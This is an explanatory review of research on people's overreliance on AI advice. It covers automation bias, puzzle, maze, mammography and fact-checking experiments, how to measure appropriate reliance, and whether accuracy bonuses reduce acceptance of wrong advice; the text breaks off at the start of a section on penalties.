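# Do accuracy incentives and extra deliberation time reduce overreliance on AI advice?

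## What overreliance is and why people accept wrong AI advice

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study it because people in many workplaces now decide whether to follow an AI's recommendation. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with a suggested category beside it, or a programmer accepts or rejects proposed code. This arrangement protects against AI errors only if the person rejects the wrong recommendations. Experiments show that people often accept them, even in cases they would have got right without the AI.

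Gizmodo used this puzzle as an illustration: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but it is tempting to say 100. A person working alone may notice the mistake, but one who reads "100 minutes" in a chatbot's reply, followed by a short, confident rationale, may simply type it in.

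*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment on seven reworded puzzles of this type. The researchers rigged the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random. Participants with no chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could consult it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with no advice, and that average includes the many puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence by 11.7 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

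### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) measures overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires telling the two apart. Someone who always ignores the AI never overrelies, but also loses the 25 points that good advice added in the puzzle experiment.

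In a stricter sense, overreliance means doing worse on the cases where the AI is wrong than one would have done without it. The rate at which people accept wrong advice can overstate this. Participants who opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 79.8% of the time, but some of them would have given that answer without help. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that intuition suggests.

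*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the strict sense, because participants gave their own answers first. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions alone. An AI assistant later argued against the correct answer that each student held most confidently (average confidence 95%). After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer. When a one-line message only named the wrong answer, 17% switched. Chance would account for about 3%.

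Both senses describe what people do, which can differ from what they feel. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust for this reason: trust guides the intention to rely, but actual reliance can also depend on other things, such as a wish to save time or reduce workload. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues where nobody learned the correct answers, participants rated an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions as less accurate than one that had been right on all four. Yet on the fifth question they followed the two at almost the same rate, 89% and 90%. A reviewer who says they are sceptical of a tool may therefore still accept nearly everything it recommends.

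### Automation bias in aviation and medicine

The idea of overreliance predates chatbots. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the term to human factors research in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument, drawn from aviation, that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". The article also describes a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

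The most quoted medical figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops compare wrong advice with correct advice, which presumably raised accuracy, so they do not show how far wrong advice pulled the radiologists below their unaided accuracy.

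*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's accuracy at reading X-rays before and after AI feedback, and found a much smaller effect than the mammography study. Accuracy fell 4.8 points after wrong feedback and rose 13.4 points after correct feedback. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The tasks and readers in the two studies differ too much to say what share of the gap comes from the choice of comparison, but quoting the mammography result as the size of automation bias probably overstates it.

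Overreliance also affects how AI systems are trained and evaluated. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People compare or score answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. If a rater accepts a convincing wrong answer, training rewards it, and the next model may produce more answers that are convincing but wrong. If a grader makes the same mistake in an evaluation, the model's score comes out too high. These errors are hard to catch later because developers check everything else against human judgments.

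None of the experiments above tested professional raters, so applying the results to them is an inference. But raters judging hard questions may seldom learn the true answer, and Jones and colleagues tested students in that situation. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question still persuaded 48% of them to abandon a correct answer they had held with high confidence.

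### Three explanations of why people accept wrong advice

One explanation comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). People use slow thinking when something feels uncertain or contradictory. On this account, a fluent AI answer removes that feeling, so people accept the answer before they start to reason carefully. Shaw and Nave treat the AI as a "System 3" outside the brain and call adopting its output with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one sum while the person still directs the reasoning. With or without a third system, interrupting the quick acceptance should help by giving slow reasoning a chance to start.

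Personality data partly fit this account. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. They also opened the chatbot less often. Among participants who opened it, however, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they adopted its answer.

The conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded are harder to square with the view that people simply take whatever answer appears. If they did, a one-line hint should have worked about as well as a discussion, but the discussion swayed more than twice as many people. About half of the people receiving advice asked probing questions. Many of them were thinking, but with bad information, and interrupting people does not give them better information.

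Another explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their final answer towards it, even when they go on to think. Vasconcelos and colleagues list it among the causes that earlier researchers proposed. If anchoring causes overreliance, people should rely less on the AI when they commit to their own answer first, which gives them a different anchor, or when they have more time to move away from the AI's answer.

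All the students in the 420-person experiment had answered first, yet 42% of those who then had a conversation switched answers, so forming an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will keep it. Confidence in that answer seems to matter, since across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade.

### Checking as a cost-benefit choice

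Vasconcelos and colleagues reject the view that overreliance is a fixed flaw of the mind. They argue that people weigh, often without noticing, what they gain by engaging with a task against the effort it takes, and accept the AI's answer when engaging does not pay. They put the account in words. As an inequality, a simple version is that a person checks the advice when

*q* × *d* × *V* > *C*

- *q* is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is wrong. This is a belief, and it can be far from the AI's real error rate.
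- *d* is the chance that checking would expose the error and lead to the right answer. It depends on the person's knowledge and on what there is to check against.
- *V* is how much more a right answer is worth to the person than a wrong one, whether in money, reputation or a patient's safety.
- *C* is the effort and time that checking takes, in the same units as *V*.

Suppose a reviewer believes that one in five recommendations is wrong, would catch three in four errors by checking, and gains $1 for being right. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.75 × $1, or 15 cents. If checking feels like 20 cents' worth of effort, the reviewer accepts the recommendation without checking it. Doubling the reward or halving the effort would make checking worthwhile, so the account predicts that higher pay and easier checking both reduce overreliance. But neither may help if the reviewer believes the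 AI is never wrong, because the expected gain from checking is then zero, whatever the bonus.

The inequality leaves out the risk that a person may check good advice and wrongly reject it. If the person is poor at checking and the AI is usually right, these mistakes can outweigh the errors that checking catches, and the person then does better to accept the advice without checking it. Shaw and Nave likewise say that deferring to a statistically better system can be optimal.

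Vasconcelos and colleagues measured something close to the monetary value people place on saving effort. Their participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested one of four exits. In one study, 76 people chose repeatedly between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with the suggestion plus an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer towards the amount at which participants would value the two options equally. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a path drawn on the maze than for the same path written out in words. The stakes were tiny, as 100 credits were worth ten cents at most.

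The three accounts overlap, so a remedy's success is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it. A bonus could work by changing whether people think checking the advice is worth the effort, or by prompting slow reasoning. A forced pause could work by breaking a habit or, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, by making blind acceptance more burdensome.

### Why explanations alone often failed

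Vasconcelos and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, explaining the AI's answers mostly did not reduce overreliance. Where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Before turning to accuracy incentives and extra deliberation time, many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people see when the AI's reasons were bad.

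They think those explanations didn't help because they saved people no work. Checking an AI's argument about a passage of text takes about as much reading as answering the question oneself. They used mazes to vary how much work an explanation saved. Drawing the AI's path on the maze made no notable difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which were slow to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" reduced overreliance no more than giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after passing illegally through a wall, people never accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 participants saw that version.

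In these mazes, every wrong answer showed a path going through a wall, so the error was visible. Few real explanations make errors so easy to see. The blue path may also have worked because people noticed the error without deciding to check for it, which would fit the dual-process account equally well.

A model's written reasoning has helped doctors less. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after a biased AI answer, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was.

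Conversation, where the AI can argue its case, had more mixed effects. Jones and colleagues looked at the earlier questions in the 420-student experiment, among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant. Conversation persuaded these students 81% of the time when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints persuaded them 25% of the time when right and 32% when wrong. Students could judge the assistant's arguments to some degree, but they also accepted more wrong answers from conversation than from hints.

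### Four remedies

If showing reasons is not enough, the remaining options change the conditions under which people decide. An accuracy incentive pays people for correct final answers or penalises wrong ones, and a larger bonus did reduce overreliance in the mazes. Extra deliberation time removes a deadline or sets a minimum wait so that people can reason before they answer. A cognitive forcing function adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in 2021. Delayed reveal withholds the AI's answer until the person has waited, asked for it or given their own answer. Any of the four could also lead people to reject more good advice, so reducing overreliance does not necessarily improve decisions.

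## How to measure whether a remedy works

A remedy can make people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad, so a study that counts only how often they accept wrong advice can make a useless remedy look effective. An unusual mix of right and wrong advice in the study can also make a good remedy look harmful, or the reverse.

### What a fair test needs

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot experiment with most of the parts of a fair test. In it, 121 people decided on loan applications with an AI recommending whether to lend. They saw the recommendation either alone or with one of two kinds of explanation, assigned at random. Everyone judged the same 12 applications, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

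Random assignment matters because people who choose to work slowly, or who sign up for a bonus, may be more careful to begin with. Giving every group the same cases prevents a remedy from looking effective just because its group got easier ones. Researchers also need to know the right answers so that they can analyse right and wrong advice separately. In lending, nobody can observe what a refused loan would have earned, so Jakubik and colleagues scored decisions against estimated returns.

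Chatbot answers are harder to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, they can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a reviewer approves a summary with nine true statements and one false one, "accepted wrong advice" is a poor description of the decision, so researchers have to score each statement separately.

The loan pilot had no group that judged the applications without AI, so it could not measure overreliance in the strict sense. Such a group has to judge the same cases as the group with AI, because an AI may err on cases that people also find hard.

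### The main measures

For accept-or-reject decisions, the basic measures are:

- Agreement with wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Override rate for wrong advice = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Override rate for right advice = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations
- Loss against the unaided baseline = accuracy without AI − accuracy with AI, both on the cases where the AI is wrong

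The 14-point drop in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment is a loss of this kind. A good reviewer overrides wrong advice often and right advice rarely, so a single overall override rate is a poor measure of how well someone reviews. Jakubik and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time, people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations could get anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of their decisions right, depending on which recommendations they follow.

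Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that track changes of mind. Each person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The measures use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
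- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice scores 1 on each. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases. Two common alternatives ignore whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

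Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce overreliance by itself, or anchor people to their own answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that many real decisions don't include this step. Answering first is also one form of delayed reveal, so a comparison group that does it has already received part of the remedy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a first answer. Using a separate unaided group avoids the problem, but researchers can then compare only averages and can't tell which individuals abandoned a right answer because of the AI's advice.

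For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that a flight covers 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. That person moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

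Giving AI advice less weight is an improvement only if the advice was worse than the person's own estimate. Researchers therefore need to report this weight separately for good and bad advice, or report how far the final estimates were from the truth.

The ratio is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. Someone who goes from 499 to 490 after the advice "500" scores −9. Some studies, including the sleep experiment, ignore the direction of the change, so a person who moves 50 km away from the advice gets the same 0.5 as one who moves 50 km towards it.

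### An example with 100 decisions

Suppose people make 100 decisions with two options each, and the AI is right on 60 and wrong on 40. With only two options, a person who rejects the AI's advice is right whenever the AI is wrong, and only then. Without AI, people get 70 decisions right, including 42 of the 60 that the AI gets right and 28 of the 40 that it gets wrong. We can compare two hypothetical remedies, a warning that the AI makes mistakes and a checking aid that shows the evidence for each recommendation.

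| Group | Right advice accepted (of 60) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 70 |
| AI, no remedy | 54 | 24 | 70 |
| AI with warning | 42 | 12 | 70 |
| AI with checking aid | 54 | 12 | 82 |

The warning cuts overreliance by 50%, from 24 cases of accepting wrong advice to 12, but total accuracy stays at 70 because people also make 12 new errors by rejecting correct advice. Their results now match those of people with no AI. The checking aid prevents the same 12 errors without causing new ones.

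Ranking the two remedies by the agreement fraction would put them in the wrong order. Agreement falls from 78% to 54% with the warning and only to 66% with the checking aid, so anyone who takes less agreement as a sign of more careful review would choose the warning.

The paired measures distinguish the warning from the checking aid, assuming that everyone first answers as the unaided group did and keeps any answer that the AI shares. Without a remedy, RAIR is 12 out of 18 (67%) and RSR is 16 out of 28 (57%). The warning raises RSR to 100% but cuts RAIR to zero, because everyone keeps their first answer. The checking aid also raises RSR to 100% but leaves RAIR at 67%.

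### Using the AI less or judging it better

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to accepting advice, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to finding errors in AI-assisted work. If *H* is the share of right advice a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

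- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. People with higher sensitivity are better at telling right advice from wrong. A lower criterion means they accept both kinds more readily. In these terms, people over-rely on advice when their criterion is too low for the stakes and are reflexively suspicious when it is too high.

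In the example, the warning made people stricter about accepting advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. The criterion rose from −0.77 to 0, while sensitivity was practically the same with the warning (1.05) as without a remedy (1.03). The checking aid raised sensitivity to 1.81.

Real interventions can also shift both acceptance rates in the same direction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more good advice (higher RAIR) when explanations included examples than when they listed the features the AI had used. But people also accepted more bad advice (lower RSR) with example-based explanations than with no explanation.

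Berger and colleagues' results show why it matters whether a remedy addresses the rejection of right advice or the acceptance of wrong advice. They pooled ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In 21% of all cases, people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and they adopted the advice only 34% of the time. In another 13%, their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and they kept their answer 80% of the time. People therefore got about 14% of all decisions wrong by rejecting right advice and under 3% wrong by accepting wrong advice. A remedy that only made them more suspicious would have addressed the smaller problem. Answering first may have made these people stubborn, so the balance could differ where the AI's answer appears immediately.

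Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two problems by how much performance is lost to each. In the example, the group with AI and no remedy got 70 of 100 decisions right. A perfect judge choosing between their first answers and the AI's would have got 88 right, since both were wrong in the other 12. A perfect judge who had to follow the AI as often as the group did would have got 82. Of the 18 lost decisions, 6 therefore come from following the AI too often and 12 from following it on the wrong cases.

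Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that their own judgments could add almost nothing to its accuracy. A task like that is poorly suited to testing whether a remedy helps people improve on the AI.

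### How the share of wrong advice changes the result

Experimenters often set the AI's error rate. The advice was wrong in 23% of cases across Berger and colleagues' datasets, in a third of the loan decisions, and in about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Jones and colleagues included an assistant that was wrong on every question before the last.

How often the AI is wrong in a study can reverse the conclusion about accuracy. In the example, people accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice without the warning, and 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice with it. If these rates stay the same and the AI is wrong on 10 cases in 100, the warning lowers the number of correct decisions from 85 to 70. If the AI is wrong on 40, the number stays at 70. If it is wrong on 80, the warning raises the number from 50 to 70.

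Researchers have a good reason to add errors to the AI advice they show participants. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, so it would have made about two mistakes on a typical set of 16, too few to measure how people respond to them. The researchers therefore selected reviews so that half the model's advice was wrong. But with two equally common answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Participants who accepted all of it would have scored 50%, below the roughly 55% they managed alone. Their reluctance to switch was reasonable in that experiment and is weak evidence of how people would treat the model at its normal accuracy.

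A reader can partly correct for this by weighting the experiment's two acceptance rates by the error rate of the system in use. This assumes that people would behave the same way at a different error rate, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to overrely on automation that performed well and underrelied on automation that performed badly. Someone who sees one error a week may also stop looking for errors.

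### Other choices that create or hide an effect

In some experiments the advice appears automatically, while in others, such as Shaw and Nave's, people choose whether to open it. If people open the AI's answer in half the cases where it is wrong, and accept it 80% of the time when they do, they follow wrong advice in 40% of those cases. A remedy that halves how often they open it lowers this to 20%, even if nobody gets better at checking. Comparing only the people who opened the advice can mislead, because the remedy may have changed who opens it and made the groups no longer comparable. It is safer to analyze everyone in their assigned group and report opening and accepting separately.

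If one group gets a bonus, feedback and extra time while the other gets none of them, researchers can't tell which part caused a difference between the groups. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids this problem by using four groups to test one merged recommendation and separate pieces of advice, both with and without an explanation. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of explanations under each kind of advice.

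Dropping people or answers after the remedy has begun can undo random assignment. For instance, a bonus may help inattentive people pass an attention check, so more of them stay in the bonus group's results. The paired measures carry a similar risk because they select cases by whether the first answer was correct. If a bonus makes people try harder from the start, the cases they still get wrong will be the hardest ones, and RAIR may change even if they treat advice exactly as before.

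Studies also treat extreme values of the weight of advice differently. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* changed values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, while *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* dropped values above 2 or below −1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) checked such rules by recalculating the weights with four different minimum gaps between the first estimate and the advice, and no weight moved by more than 0.02.

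Small samples make results unreliable. When each person sees only four wrong recommendations, as in the loan pilot, one decision moves an individual's score by 25 points. A reviewer can also look skilled by luck. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 two-option cases, a reviewer who accepts 7 recommendations at random will still beat it about 18% of the time. Early results often fade for this reason. For example, Schemmer and colleagues saw signs in a pretest that explanations lowered RSR, but the effect was not significant in their larger sample.

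Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI. They also note that researchers mostly measure one-off interactions. A single session cannot show whether people learn where the AI fails, or whether they start clicking through a remedy once it becomes routine.

Researchers make an error when they conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. The error is easy to miss because both statements about significance are true. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, which they counted as significant (*p* = 0.05), while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. They concluded that people were not simply relying on the AI more, since that would have lowered RSR significantly as well.

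But explanations improved discrimination only if acceptance of right advice rose more than acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice rose by 9.3 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.4, a gap of 6.9 points. Each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap has a standard error of about 6 if they are treated as independent. The result is compatible with better discrimination, but also with people accepting slightly more advice whether it was right or wrong.

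In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with merged advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But a direct test found no measurable difference between their effects on acceptance of right and wrong advice (*p* = 0.387), and the researchers warn against interpreting the higher scores as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

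It is a mistake to treat a non-significant difference as a finding. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in RAIR or RSR between high and low stakes, but interpreted a lower median RSR as a sign that high stakes made people defer more to wrong advice.

### A checklist for reading a study

- Did chance decide who got the remedy, and did all groups judge the same cases?
- How often did people accept right advice, and how often wrong advice?
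- How accurate were people on those cases without AI?
- What share of the advice was wrong, and how does it compare with the system in actual use?
- Did everyone see the advice, or only those who asked for it?
- Did anything else change along with the remedy, including a requirement to answer first?
- Which people or answers did the researchers drop, and did they set the rule in advance?
- How many people and how many wrong recommendations does the result rest on, and over what period?
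- If the claim is that people judged advice better, did anyone test whether the effect differed between right and wrong advice?

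## Paying people for correct answers

An accuracy incentive raises *V*, the value of being right, in the inequality *q* × *d* × *V* > *C*. It doesn't directly change people's suspicion of the advice (*q*) or their chance of catching an error (*d*). If the inequality is roughly right, a bonus should help most where people already suspect the AI and can find its mistakes when they look. In some experiments, paying people greatly reduced how much wrong advice they accepted, but in one it made no visible difference.

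### A higher rate for each correct maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of money in their maze task. They recruited 114 people through the paid-study website Prolific to work on the large mazes, 50 squares by 50. Each person earned $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the test and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. All of them had practised with feedback and had seen the AI make a mistake, but they got no feedback during the test.

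People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the fifty-cent rate than at the one-cent rate. The estimated effect was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). Vasconcelos and colleagues do not name the unit, but it is almost certainly log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. It can't be percentage points, because another estimate in the same paper has an interval that runs past 150. If the unit is log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at fifty. Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at one cent would then accept about 28% at fifty cents, with a 95% interval from 19% to 40%.

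Fifty cents per maze was a large bonus relative to the base payment of $4 for 20 minutes. The design implies about eight mazes at each rate, so a perfect score would have added about $4 at the high rate, doubling the base payment, and about eight cents at the low rate.

The contrast between the rates may have added to the effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave everyone both rates because people judge a payment against what they are used to. But someone who has just earned fifty cents a maze may stop trying when the rate drops to one cent. Since no group worked without a bonus, it is unclear how much of the difference came from extra care at the high rate and how much from carelessness at the low one.

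Drawing the AI's path on the maze, which made its errors visible, had a larger effect than multiplying the payment by fifty. The estimate for the drawn path was 2.47 on the same scale, so the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about twelve times as high without it.

The result rests on few decisions, because each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report only how often people accepted wrong suggestions, so their results would not show whether people rejected more right ones. An increase in those rejections seems unlikely in a maze, since anyone who traces the route carefully will find that a right suggestion is right. In most other tasks, people can still think carefully and reject a right suggestion.

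### Pay and feedback together

Shaw and Nave measured both sides, again using their seven puzzles and rigged chatbot. The puzzles are adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Participants typed their own answers and could open a ChatGPT (GPT-4o) window beside a question to ask anything, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions controlled only its responses about the puzzle on the screen.

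Their third experiment tested incentives on 450 people from Prolific. The 212 people in the control group got no bonus or feedback. The other 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

When people opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they overrode it 20.0% of the time in the control group and 42.3% of the time with pay and feedback. Those with pay and feedback also followed correct advice a little more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become suspicious. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Shaw and Nave also tested directly whether the effect differed between right and wrong advice, and it clearly did.

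That looks like better judgment of advice, but accuracy without the chatbot complicates this interpretation. Each participant answered one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the sequence, which gives a baseline for each group.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
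| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss when the chatbot was wrong | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

People who received pay and feedback did better in every situation, but wrong chatbot answers lowered their accuracy by more points than the other group's. As a share of unaided accuracy, the loss was almost the same, 28% without pay and feedback and 29% with them.

The override rate could double without any change in how people treat advice. People have a reason to reject the chatbot's wrong answer of "100 minutes" only if they have worked out that the correct answer is 5 minutes. Pay and feedback raised the share of people who could solve a puzzle alone by about 22 percentage points, so more people could tell that the chatbot was wrong. This could also explain the higher sensitivity.

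The baselines are rough because each person contributed only one puzzle. The loss grew by 7 points, with a standard error of about 5 assuming the four percentages are independent, so the true loss may have grown, stayed the same or shrunk slightly. When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, pay and feedback added 18.1 points to unaided accuracy and 14.4 points to accuracy with a wrong chatbot, which would mean that the loss grew by less than 4 points. Neither calculation suggests that overreliance in the strict sense fell.

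Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was available, pay and feedback together raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.3%, and people got more puzzles right whether the chatbot was right or wrong. That might satisfy an employer who wants fewer errors in the final answers, but wrong advice could still make people less accurate than they would have been on their own.

The experiment cannot show whether the money contributed anything, because participants got either both feedback and payment for correct answers or neither. Feedback alone could have produced the whole improvement. People who copy the chatbot's answer and are immediately marked wrong learn that it makes mistakes. If they are marked wrong after typing the first answer that comes to mind, they learn that these are trick questions, which would help them on the puzzles even without the chatbot. Payment also gives online participants a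 reason to look answers up, although Shaw and Nave told them not to use outside help.

Even with pay and feedback, the accuracy of people who opened the chatbot at least twice depended heavily on whether it was right. They scored 44 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 50 points in the control group. Before learning the result, participants also reported about the same confidence in their answers whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

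### A bonus that slowed raters down

Raters who check AI-written text are closer to the people who would get such a bonus in practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which people from Prolific judged whether single sentences were factually accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Raters could search the web, and some also saw the output of an AI fact-checker. One version showed search results and quotations from web pages, and a fuller version added the AI's reasoning and verdict.

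The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of them, a lower share than people got right working alone. Most systems would send such cases to a human reviewer, so the raters worked on the cases where their judgment mattered most.

For the bonus experiments, Jain and colleagues recruited new groups of raters and offered them double pay for each hour worked if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The bonus made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in any group. Unaided raters were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it. Accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it among raters who saw only search results and quotations, and it was also slightly lower with the bonus among those who saw the full version.

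On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the accuracy of unaided raters rose from 61.4% without a bonus to 67.1% with one. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did not improve. They trailed the unaided raters by 0.77 in log-odds without the bonus and by 1.11 with it, and this 0.34 increase equals the unaided raters' improvement. Converted into percentages, the estimates imply that raters who saw the AI's output got roughly 40% of these sentences right, with or without the bonus.

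The bonus therefore seems to have helped people who worked alone but not people who were shown a wrong verdict. The evidence that it helped unaided raters is weak, because their improvement only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049) and was one of eight tests in the bonus analysis. The evidence from assisted raters is firmer on the size of the remaining gap, but the experiment could have missed a change of several points among them. The assisted bonus groups also worked a week later than their comparison groups.

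The raters responded to the bonus by spending longer on each sentence, and the extra time was about the same whichever version of the assistant they saw. They were apparently willing to put in more effort, but it did not help them find more of the AI's errors. A high *V* and a low *d* in the inequality would produce this result.

When this fact-checker's verdict was wrong, its reasoning still cited real web pages and quoted them word for word. To catch the mistake, a rater might have had to notice that a source was irrelevant or search for one that the AI had missed. Raters who saw the quotations without the reasoning and verdict did not overrely in the strict sense, with or without the bonus. As in the mazes, the information people saw affected overreliance more than the money they could earn.

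The 80% threshold may have weakened the incentive. Raters in the main experiments completed about 36 sentences each. A rater with a 70% chance of getting each one right has about an 11% chance of reaching 80% overall, and a rater at 60% has less than a 1% chance. For the second rater, catching one more error barely improves the chance of reaching the threshold. The real odds were somewhat better because raters also judged some sentences on which the AI was more confident, and these were probably easier. Still, many raters who understood their own accuracy would have had little reason to try harder.

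### Losing money for a wrong answer

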